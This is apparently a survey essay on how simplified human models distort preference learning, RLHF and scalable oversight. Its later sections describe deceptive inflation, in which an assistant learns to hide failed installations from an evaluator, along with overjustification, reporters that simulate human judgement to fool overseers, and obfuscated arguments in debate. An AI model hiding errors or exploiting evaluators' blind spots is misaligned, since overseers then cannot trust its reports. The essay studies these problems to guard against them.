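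Asking people to compare outcomes can reveal more than watching them act. Perfectly consistent comparisons might show that a woman prefers cake to fruit and fruit to salad, but not whether she would take fruit over a coin toss between cake and salad. If she makes Boltzmann-rational errors, their frequency also shows how strong her preferences are. Suppose β is 1, and she picks cake over fruit 95 per cent of the time and fruit over salad 55 per cent. Cake is then about 2.9 units better than fruit, and fruit only 0.2 better than salad, so the coin toss is better than fruit on average. Noisy answers are more informative here than perfect ones, but only if the noise has exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human data rarely fit such assumptions perfectly.

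### Values that people never show

People also care about many things that their behaviour never reveals. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting these the value generalization problem. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had occasion to run away from one. Some preferences can be inferred from those of similar people, as when a music service guesses whether a listener will like an unfamiliar band. This method is less useful for highly personal situations, and useless for new technologies or disasters that nobody has experienced.

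De Font-Reaulx proposes inferring unseen values from known ones, because people value many things as a means to something else. The value of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes x:

V(o) = r(o) + sum over x of (expected value of x's possible results if o happens − the same if o does not happen)

In his example, Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want the flu. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10 per cent to 4. The vaccination is then worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If she thought she was already immune, the vaccination would be worth nothing to her. Conversely, an AI system that sees her get vaccinated can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict that she would like better ventilation in her office, even if she has never mentioned it. A system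 that only recorded vaccination as rewarding might book her a second injection with no benefit.

This proposal is promising when a system already knows someone's basic values and beliefs. It doesn't solve the cake-eater problem, because it assumes that people connect means to ends sensibly, which is an assumption about the planner. Miriam might also have got the vaccine only because her employer required it. In support of the proposal, de Font-Reaulx says he can confidently predict that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either. But he can do so because they probably share basic values such as health. If someone had an unusual basic value that had never affected anything they did, the method would miss it.

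De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do about a person's false beliefs. Suppose a man values the pleasure of smoking at 5 and a serious illness at −100. He believes that smoking raises his risk of illness by one percentage point, so the formula gives smoking a value of 4. If it actually raises the risk by 15 points, the formula should give −10. Calculating both values exactly would not determine whether the system should buy him cigarettes.

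## What simplified human models do to preference learning

Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to teach a language model what people want. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the one they think is better. Developers fit a reward function to these choices, then train the language model to write responses that score highly. RLHF relies on a very simple human model, and errors in that model carry over to the reward function.

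### The human model behind a comparison

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, present it, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

where r is the score that the reward function gives to a response. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β left out, so r is really β times what the response is worth to the annotator.

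In practice r is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The developers assume the rest of the model: that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores, that it follows this particular curve, and that one set of scores and one level of reliability describe every annotator on every comparison.

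Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73 per cent of the time. The difference in scores must then be about 1, because exp(1) / (exp(1) + 1) is 0.73. That difference is β times the difference in reward, so A may be worth 1 more than B to people who choose with a β of 1, or 10 more to people who choose with a β of 0.1. Collecting more comparisons of A and B would give a more precise estimate of the 73 per cent, but it would not separate β from the difference in reward.

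If β is the same throughout, a wrong value only stretches or shrinks all the scores together, which doesn't change how they rank responses. The confusion does more damage when β varies from one kind of comparison to another. Suppose annotators can easily see whether a response is clear (β = 2) but find it hard to judge whether it is accurate (β = 0.5). Extra clarity is worth 1 to them and extra accuracy is worth 2. They choose the clearer of two equally accurate responses 88 per cent of the time, and the more accurate of two equally clear ones 73 per cent of the time. The fitted scores are then 2 for clarity and 1 for accuracy. If the language model has to choose between being clear and being accurate, its training will favour clarity, although the annotators care twice as much about accuracy. (Evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did are an extreme case of this.)

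### Pooling annotators

β also differs between people. Suppose half the comparisons come from careful annotators with a β of 3 and half from hurried ones with a β of 0.1, and that they all want the same things.

| How much more A is worth than B | Careful annotators choose A | Hurried annotators choose A | Pooled | Fitted difference in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 52% | 74% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 55% | 77% | 1.2 |
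| 4 | Almost 100% | 60% | 80% | 1.4 |

A difference four times as large gets a fitted score only a third larger, because the careful annotators can't choose the better option more than 100 per cent of the time and the hurried ones are still close to guessing. The pooled reward function therefore understates whatever matters most. If A is worth 1 more than B, and B is worth 1 more than C, no set of scores fits all three comparisons. Scores that fit the first two imply that people will choose A over C 89 per cent of the time, but they do so only 77 per cent of the time.

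When annotators want the same things, the better response in each pair still wins most of the pooled comparisons. This can fail when they disagree. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to Anna, who has a β of 3, and B is worth 2 more than A to Ben, who has a β of 0.2. Anna chooses A 95 per cent of the time and Ben chooses B 60 per cent of the time, so A wins 68 per cent of the pooled comparisons. If it makes sense to add Anna's and Ben's values together, B is the better choice, but A wins because Anna chooses more consistently and so has more influence on the pooled data.

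Developers could estimate a separate β for each annotator by giving them all the same comparisons. But someone who chooses response A 52 per cent of the time may be careless or may only slightly prefer it. To tell these apart, developers would have to assume that annotators' preferences are about equally strong, or find other evidence of carelessness, such as how long each annotator spends reading.

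### Which mistakes are harmless

Besides having the wrong β, a human model can use the wrong formula or include wrong assumptions about what a person believes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows which of these errors matter when a learning program has unlimited data on how someone acts. The person follows one rule, but the program assumes another and infers a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule. The table gives the results for a program that assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational.

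| What the program gets wrong | Does it still find the person's best policy? | Does it still rank all policies correctly? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of β, if β is the same in every situation | Yes | Yes |
| The formula for mistakes, if the person still chooses the best action more often than any other | Yes | Not always |
| How much the person discounts later rewards | Not always | Not always |
| What the person thinks their actions will lead to | Not always | Not always |

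The second row allows for large departures from the formula. A man might choose his best option 40 per cent of the time and two others 35 and 25 per cent of the time, for reasons the formula doesn't describe, and the program would still identify his best policy. Skalse and Abate prove that a program that assumes perfect rationality isn't robust to any error in that assumption. The second row's guarantee covers only the environment in which the person was acting, so it doesn't help with clarity and accuracy, because the language model has to trade one for the other and the annotators never did.

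Assuming the wrong discount rate causes problems because rewards that cancel out over time at one rate don't cancel at another. Suppose a reward loses 10 per cent of its value to a woman with each step of delay, but the program assumes 9 per cent. The program could add to its reward function 910 for entering the kitchen, −90 for each step she stays there and −1,000 for leaving. At 9 per cent these amounts cancel, so the program fits her behaviour as well as before. At her real rate, they add between 10 and 100 to the value of each visit, depending on how long she stays. If nothing else in her life has a reward above 1, an assistant that maximised this reward function at her real discount rate would try to keep her in the kitchen all day.

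Skalse and Abate originally presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would lead to a similar ranking of policies. Two years later, they examined this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), using a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They found that an error in the discount rate or in the assumed effects of actions, however small, can put the learned reward function 0.5 or more from the true one, a distance they call very large.

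These are worst cases. A program that favoured small rewards would probably not add 910 for entering the kitchen. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of these results, but the true reward function must still be allowed. Discounting also matters less when annotators compare two finished poems than when they compare two plans whose effects come years later.

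They also prove that errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a limited sample, can never be small enough to guarantee a nearly correct reward function. This holds for every human model in which the policy changes smoothly with the reward function. One reason is that people with opposite preferences can behave almost identically, as when one man chooses cake over salad 50.1 per cent of the time and another chooses salad 50.1 per cent of the time. If the first man barely cares which he gets, mistaking him for the second does him little harm. But if his β is 0.001, the same 50.1 per cent means that cake is worth 4 more to him than salad.

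### When better models give better rewards

Researchers can keep improving human models but will never have a perfect one. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) therefore ask whether a small error in the human model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. They find that the error in the reward can be large, but that it stays small under certain assumptions.

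A heating dial that turns from 0 to 1 illustrates their bad case. A man's taste is a number θ, and the higher it is, the more he likes high settings. An observer sees him set the dial to 1, assumes he is Boltzmann-rational, and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact θ is close to 0, but people with his taste, and only they, hugely overvalue a tiny range of settings around 1. The range can be so narrow that he hardly ever chooses a setting within it, so his choices overall are almost the same as the observer's model predicts for someone with his taste. The estimate of θ is still about as wrong as it could be.

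Hong and colleagues prove that such a quirk exists for any set of observations if the actions vary continuously, like the dial. However small the allowed difference between the person and the model, the squared error in the reward parameters can exceed half its largest possible value. They consider this unlikely in practice because the quirk has to occur at exactly the actions that the observer happened to see. The man would also usually choose a different setting, so the observation is unrepresentative.

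Their positive result uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is zero only when they are identical. If two assumptions hold, then on average

squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's.

The number c is larger when people's choices respond more strongly to what they want. Because the bound is on the squared error, reducing the divergence a hundredfold reduces the bound on the error itself only tenfold.

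One assumption is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other, strong log-concavity, requires among other things that choices don't switch back as a reward grows. If raising the reward of chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, raising it further must not make them return to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple maze can violate this requirement. In their maze, going up is the best move when the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

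They also tested the relationship in simulations. In one set of mazes, a walker could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. Lava lay on the way, and 30 per cent of steps went in the wrong direction. Some walkers underestimated this risk, and others cared too much about immediate rewards. A program that assumed neither bias estimated the goal's value. Its error grew with the divergence between the walker and the program's model of it, without sudden jumps.

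In another experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the players and treated this program as the true human. A second program then inferred the pad's position using a human model that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. Its estimate improved as the share of imitation in the mixture increased.

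This is encouraging, but mixing in more of the right answer is an unusually smooth way to improve a model. Real research tends to correct one bias at a time, and biases can offset each other. A man may overrate takeaways when he thinks of them but often forget that he could order one, and so order about as many as he would with neither bias. A model that ignores both biases gets his taste right, while one that corrects only for the overrating underestimates how much he likes takeaways. The bound still holds, because the half-corrected model predicts his behaviour worse, even though it describes his psychology better.

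Hong and colleagues also prove that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the proof assumes that there is a single best reward function. That assumption fails in the kitchen example, where infinitely many reward functions fit equally well. The experiments had only one unknown number, the value of the goal or the position of the pad, so rewards could not cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is false in most real cases and that log-concavity is hard to interpret. They add that comparing parameters can mislead, because multiplying every reward by 100 changes the parameters greatly without changing any preferences. For a reward function with very many parameters, such as a neural network, their warning seems more relevant than the reassuring experiments, though neither result accounts for any preference the training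 method has for simple solutions.

### Richer models of people

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random, whereas many real mistakes are systematic. A model that includes systematic mistakes can avoid errors and can also learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person choosing between two prizes near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away whatever the prizes are worth, so an observer learns nothing about their value. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger prize, but the observer can tell which prize is larger only if they know the person is an optimist.

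An observer who doesn't know a person's bias could try to learn it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, replaced the assumed planner with one that could be trained, like a neural network, to match a person's behaviour. This sometimes gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias did. However, the trained planner only approximated real planning, and the accuracy this lost far outweighed the gain. Networks developed since then may approximate planning better.

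The method's need for extra information is more lasting. According to Hong and colleagues, the method uses demonstrations from many similar tasks, and its inventors concluded that it is difficult without prior knowledge. This is expected because any reward function is consistent with any behaviour, given some planner.

A more restrictive approach is to assume that people plan sensibly but stop early. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) model each person as running a planning algorithm for an unknown number of steps, called the budget, before acting. Their program infers the budget and the person's goal together. The chess player who keeps losing her queen looks only two moves ahead, and the trap takes three. Under the Boltzmann formula, her blunder is a random slip that becomes less likely the more she values her queen. Under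 the budget model, she will fall for the trap again however much she values her queen, because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see it.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on inferring destinations from routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures such as players' skill, which suggests they measured something real. However, the researcher has to choose the planning algorithm and needs enough data on each person's or group's behaviour to tell a small budget from an unusual goal. If a chess player evaluates positions differently from the chosen algorithm, the method will still describe her in terms of how far ahead she looks.

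People also simplify the situation before they start planning. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and much prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is open, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

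Rane and colleagues used mazes with hidden shortcuts to compare two programs. One inferred only what the walker wanted, and the other also inferred whether the walker knew about the shortcuts. In the hardest case, the walker didn't know about them and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The first program gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the second got it right. When 100 people judged the same walks, their conclusions were much closer to the second program's.

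The second program needed a list of the ways a walker might misunderstand the maze, and here the list had only two entries. It also needed the one maze where the preferred goal was within reach, because in the other two a walker who didn't know about the shortcuts would have behaved the same way whichever goal she preferred.

All these models assume that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers someone who is still finding out, such as a film fan trying different genres. The paper first assumes only that her average loss from not always making the best choice shrinks towards zero over time, a weak condition called no regret. An observer can then simply guess that her favourite genre is the one she chose last. The observer's total loss from acting on these guesses is at most slightly more than her own.

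No method can guarantee learning anything else about her preferences. Suppose she watches a thriller every night from the start. She may like all genres equally, or she may like only thrillers. Her choices have no regret in either case, so for any method of estimating her rewards, there is a possible viewer for whom the estimates never improve. This is an information limit, and it matters when the cinema has no thrillers and an assistant has to pick something else.

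The result is better if she chooses according to the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of her own tastes that become more accurate over time. The observer counts how often she has chosen each genre and converts the frequencies into rewards. If she has watched 73 thrillers and 27 comedies, the difference in reward is ln(73/27)/β, or about 1/β. Her early experiments distort the count, but their effect fades. The method requires her to have tried every genre and is least accurate for those she rarely chooses. The observer must still know β, because the 73 per cent fits a different reward difference for each value of β. The paper acknowledges that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need to know her rewards exactly, and that people with limited minds do not behave this way.

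Mazes, landing games and chess are much simpler than the tasks people give to language models. To find out whether a richer human model improves a language model, developers could fit a plain Bradley-Terry model and the richer one to the same comparisons, use each to train a language model, and ask judges with far more time than the annotators to compare the two language models' outputs. Checking that the richer model predicts the annotators better wouldn't be enough, because it could predict their mistakes while still counting them as preferences.

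### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

When researchers use a human model to forecast an average, errors about individuals partly cancel. Training a language model has the opposite effect because it searches for responses with high scores, including those the reward function overrates. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that annotators' comparisons cover only a small part of what a language model could write. The data do little to constrain the scores of other responses, so optimisation can amplify the errors in those scores.

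The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N responses and a program returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one response in a thousand is worthless but scores 10 points too high, enough to beat any correctly scored response. All other scores are correct. The table shows how often best-of-N returns a worthless response.

| Responses written (N) | Chance that the program returns a worthless one |
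|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

As N grows, the search goes from mostly finding better responses to mostly finding the error. Testing the reward function on ordinary responses would give little warning of this, because its average squared error on them is only 0.1. Hanneke and colleagues mention that average as one measure of a reward function's quality, yet this function is useless for a thorough search.

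RLHF changes the language model itself. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training maximises

average score − λ × KL divergence from the original model.

The best solution multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that all the other responses have the same score. The share of worthless responses then rises from 0.1 per cent to only 0.7 per cent if λ is 5, but to 96 per cent if λ is 1.

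The effect of λ also depends on the annotators' β. Each score is β times the true reward, so comparisons from more consistent annotators produce larger differences in scores, and the same λ then lets the language model move further from the original. Developers can adjust λ by trial and error without knowing β, but a single λ can't correct for a β that differs between clarity and accuracy.

Developers can also look for the errors before the optimiser finds them. Formenti and colleagues fit several preference models to the same comparisons. The models tend to disagree more where data is scarce, so a comparison on which they disagree may need a human judgement. The researchers then train two language models to find such comparisons. One is trained to write a response that causes little disagreement, and the other to read it and write an alternative that causes as much as possible.

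In small experiments, this produced more comparisons on which the preference models disagreed strongly and got the answer wrong. An artificial judge, rather than people, supplied the right answers. The approach can show where annotators should do more work, but Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the preference models may all agree on a wrong answer. This is especially likely when the models share a faulty assumption. If they all assume a single β, they will all score clarity at twice the value of accuracy, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the score is reliable.

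Hanneke and colleagues show that, under the right assumptions, a program can learn to pick a good response with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. They assume that responses are either good or bad, that annotators label them without error, and that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one and isn't too rich, in a sense they define precisely. The original language model only has to produce good responses some of the time. If 10 per cent of its responses are good, for example, 46 attempts are enough to give a 99 per cent chance of at least one good response. The theorem doesn't cover mistaken labels or a true reward function outside the set, and a simplified human model can cause both problems.

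## What limited human models mean for oversight

When an annotator can't see everything an AI did, her ratings depend on what she thinks happened as well as on what she wants. For example, if she compares two AI agents that have each spent an hour working on her computer, she may see only a summary and a log, and has to guess the rest. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) mentions an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, evaluators sometimes thought it had succeeded and rated it well.

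Developers can learn from such ratings by modelling the evaluator's beliefs, asking the AI system what really happened, or designing oversight that needs only a very simple model of the evaluator.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from an evaluator who sees only part of an outcome. She makes an observation o and assigns a probability B(s | o) to each sequence of events s that could lie behind it. If G(s) is what a sequence is worth to her, she judges the observation by its average value:

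value of o = sum over s of B(s | o) × G(s).

The belief matrix has a row for each observation and a column for each sequence, and its entries are the probabilities the human evaluator assigns to the sequences given what she observed. She values an observation at the average value of the sequences, weighted by these probabilities. When she compares two observations, she follows the Boltzmann formula, but with these averages in place of the true values. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it gives each sequence the average value of what she observed.

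In one example, an assistant has installed one program and may try to install a second, but the second installation sometimes fails. The evaluator reads only the log.

| What the assistant does about the second program | What the log shows | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs it | Success | 11 |
| Fails and leaves the error in the log | Error | −4 |
| Fails and hides the error | Nothing | −5 |
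| Does not try | Nothing | 1 |

Suppose the log is empty, and she thinks it equally likely that the assistant hid a failure or never tried. The average is −2, which is better than −4, so training teaches the assistant to hide its errors even though she would rather see them. This stops only if she is more than five-sixths sure that an empty log means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues call this fault deceptive inflation, in which the system gets a better rating by making the evaluator overestimate what it has achieved.

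An evaluator's suspicion can also lead the assistant to make worse choices. If the installation succeeds only one time in ten, the assistant should not try, because an attempt is worth −2.5 on average and not trying is worth 1. But an evaluator who is 90 per cent sure that an empty log means a hidden failure values an empty log at −4.4, which is lower than the average value of an attempt. The assistant then learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing. This is called overjustification, in which a system gives up something the evaluator wants in order to stop her underestimating it.

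When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the right action. An assistant that tries and hides its failures leaves an excellent-looking log when it succeeds and an empty one when it fails. An assistant that never tries always leaves an empty log, so hiding failures always gets better ratings than not trying. Lang and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where each sequence always produces the same observation. If one policy looks best to the evaluator but isn't, and another is best but doesn't look best to her, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the second.

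### What ratings reveal when developers know the evaluator's beliefs

Developers who knew the belief matrix could put it into their human model. They would then stop mistaking what the evaluator saw for what happened, but they could still learn only averages over outcomes she can't tell apart from her ratings. Suppose an AI system can bring about outcomes a, b and c. The evaluator recognises a, but b and c look the same to her, and she believes them equally likely.

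| Possible values | a | b | c | Her rating of a | Her rating of b or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she wants | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| b raised by 1, c lowered by 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| b raised by 10, c lowered by 10 | 5 | 14 | −6 | 5 | 4 |

Every row produces the same ratings, so no number of ratings would be enough to tell the rows apart. (If she thought b was 70 per cent likely, raising b by 3 and lowering c by 7 would leave her ratings unchanged.) This is an information limit, and a camera that showed the difference between b and c would remove it.

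Knowing her beliefs can even lead to a worse choice. Ordinary RLHF would value a at 5 and the other two at 4, so it would correctly choose a. A program with the right belief matrix might settle on the last row and choose b. Lang and colleagues give a similar example and leave open how a program should choose among value functions that fit the ratings equally well. One option is to act cautiously whenever those functions disagree. In their small tests with simulated evaluators, accounting for beliefs led to the best policy in three of four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. They attribute one of the three successes to luck because the ratings had not determined which policy was best.

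The ambiguity sometimes disappears because the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its steps. Suppose a man can't tell whether his cleaner spent Monday morning dusting or ironing. If he watches her do each on other days, and each job is worth the same to him every day, his ratings of those days determine the value of both jobs. In Lang and colleagues' algebra, a change to the values is undetectable only if the belief matrix maps it to zero and some set of rewards for individual steps could produce it.

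Lang and colleagues prove that, when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. How small the error must be depends on how much the evaluator's beliefs differ from one observation to another. Suppose b is worth 14 to her and c is worth 4. After one observation she thinks b has a probability of 50 per cent, and after another 60 per cent, so she rates the observations at 9 and 10. If developers assume 55 per cent instead of 60, they will infer that b is worth 19 and c is worth −1, so she will seem to dislike c when she actually likes it.

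### Modelling what the evaluator notices

Nobody holds a probability for every possible sequence of events in a computer's memory, and no developer could write such a matrix down. Lang and Forré therefore describe an evaluator's beliefs by features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. They assume that she likes or dislikes each feature by a fixed amount, and that these amounts add up:

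rating = sum over features of (how much of it she thinks is there) × (how much she likes it).

The true value is calculated with the same formula, using the amount of each feature that is actually present. Developers who know what the rater noticed can use her ratings to work out how much she likes each feature, then apply those figures to what actually happened.

Suppose a reviewer rates a working program at 1 and a working program with an obvious security flaw at −4, so the flaw is worth −5 to her. She also rates a third program at 1 because she misses a subtle flaw in it. Developers who know she missed it can treat that 1 as a rating of the program she thought she was reading, and correct the value of the actual program to −4.

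If she never noticed a flaw in any program, her ratings would fit any attitude to flaws, including liking them. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no such ambiguity remains. This is guaranteed if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features she believed were present in the things she rated. She can therefore misjudge many outcomes, as long as she notices every important feature often enough, and in different enough combinations, for her ratings to reflect its value.

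We can't realistically know exactly which features the evaluator uses, so Lang and Forré ask when a different model is good enough. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. They prove that a complete model that covers the true one is good enough, because any rewards in it that reproduce the evaluator's ratings also give every outcome its correct value.

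For example, a woman might judge a cleaning robot by how tidy her flat is overall, while its developers model each room separately. If the tidiness of the rooms adds up to overall tidiness, both in fact and in her mind, the developers' model can represent hers by giving every room the same reward. But the extra detail can create ambiguity. If she has only seen the kitchen and the bedroom equally tidy, her ratings also fit a model that gives a high reward for a tidy kitchen and none for a tidy bedroom. The developers can remove this ambiguity by requiring all rooms to count equally.

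Lang and Forré work through a case like this, in which an evaluator watches a hand and a button on a small grid from below and can't tell some positions from their mirror images. A model with a separate reward for every position covers the evaluator's model but is ambiguous. It becomes complete when mirror images are required to have equal rewards.

They also suggest how to build a covering model. The internal activity of a large AI model could supply the features, since there is evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Developers would also need a version of the AI model whose features reflect only what the evaluator notices. They could give the model only what she saw, prompt it to imitate a typical evaluator, or use a less capable copy from earlier in its training. They would then fit a reward function to her ratings using the restricted version's features and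 apply that function to the features of the full version.

The proposal is untested, and the restricted version is its weakest part. A prompt may change what a language model writes without changing how it represents a program. An earlier copy of the model may make different mistakes than a person would. Simulated individuals have so far predicted group averages better than they have predicted particular people, so a simulated typical evaluator might reproduce common blind spots but not those specific to the woman who gave the ratings. Showing the AI model only what she saw seems safest, but this works only when she missed something because it was hidden from her, not because she failed to understand it.

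### Reporting what a system knows

If an AI system represents something that the evaluator can't see, it might be simpler to ask the system about it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system predicts what a camera will show after any series of actions, and the system chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions might interfere with the camera or replace the diamond with a copy. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to represent what happens in the vault, even if none of it appears on screen.

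Developers could therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal activity, but they can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Assuming that both the predictor and the human evaluator reason with Bayesian networks, Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would give the same answers in all those cases.

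- The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the vault into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and answers whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

When the video would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. Training does not favour the translator, and it favours the simulator if people gave some wrong answers in the training data, because the simulator reproduces their mistakes. An accurate human model is therefore a disadvantage here, since it lets a reporter score well without using the predictor's inferences.

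Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this. In one of their examples, developers train a system to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't record sunshine, so the developers can't mark answers about it. The system may learn to give its own best estimate of the sunshine, or the answer that the developers would judge true. Both policies get full marks on every question the developers can check. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

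The theorem doesn't show that dishonest answers are likely, and it doesn't apply to methods that examine a system's internal activity. It resembles the argument that behaviour can't distinguish someone who loves cake from a perfectly irrational person who loves salad. The difference is that the theorem's two candidates do eventually behave differently, in cases where nobody can check the answers.

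*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to make honest generalisation more likely by training a language model under many standards of oversight, from poor to good, and telling it which standard applies. Users would then ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. The paper cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity contains patterns that track whether a statement is true, which suggests that they have the knowledge needed to answer honestly. But a model could instead learn to imitate the best evaluator it met in training, and nobody could detect this from its answers to checkable questions.

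### Whether limiting computation helps

The human simulator must reproduce a person's reasoning, whereas the direct translator can reuse computation the predictor has already done. A developer might therefore hope to rule out the simulator by limiting the reporter's computation or rewarding faster reporters. Since inference in a Bayesian network can be intractable, simulating a person who reasoned with a large one could take a lot of computation.

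Limiting computation could rule out an honest reporter, which translates what the predictor knows, and keep one that simulates human judgement. People judge a video about as fast as they watch it, so a simulator can use the same quick method or a cruder one that gives the same answers. Translation can be slow. If the predictor divides a vault ten metres wide, long and high into one-centimetre cubes, a translator that checks every cube for the diamond makes up to a billion checks. A simulator might need only a rule such as "people believe what the camera shows".

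If the predictor instead has a single internal signal for whether the diamond is in the vault, the translator needs only one step, and a limit on computation favours it. Whether the limit helps therefore depends on how closely the predictor's concepts match human ones, which developers can't learn from the reporter's training score. Christiano and colleagues discuss several other ways to favour honest reporters during training and argue that none of them is enough.

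The Alignment Research Center, which published their report, later ran a competition for better ideas. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers depend heavily on the predictor's internal state. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions, so its answers would vary less. The center's *ELK prize results* describe a reporter that defeats this proposal. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers vary a great deal but contain no more information about the diamond than the human simulator's. When the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator, this reporter is also simpler and faster than the direct translator.

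### Debate before a judge with limited time

Another approach is to model the evaluator as a polynomial-time procedure, with almost no assumptions about her psychology, and work out what she could supervise with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems, each trained to win, debate a question in front of a human judge. They showed that if both debaters play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE, while a judge who only checks one AI system's answer and supporting evidence is limited to questions in NP.

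Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with about a million steps. One states the calculation's halfway result, and the other chooses the half that they claim contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half until, after 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which a judge checks. A calculation with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would need only 100 rounds, so a judge could in principle supervise a calculation that no computer could finish. Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that debate is related to an older proof in complexity theory that repeatedly splits a problem in this way.

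The judge does little work, but the honest debater has to know the state of the calculation at its halfway point. For the longer calculation, computing that state could take 2⁹⁹ steps. The 2018 result shows that a winning honest strategy exists, but not that any real AI system could carry it out.

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version they called doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many, and the judge needs to make only a few human judgements. Their method also covers cases in which human judgements are partly random, provided that the final answer doesn't depend too sharply on the probabilities involved. Nayebi points out that the method applies only when a written record short enough for a patient person to check could in principle justify the answer. It would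 not cover an AI system that found a good strategy by some process with no such record.

A dishonest debater can still exploit the honest one's limits. It can argue for a false claim in a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong, and make the wrong step intractable to find. The honest debater may be confident that the conclusion is false but unable to show which step is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

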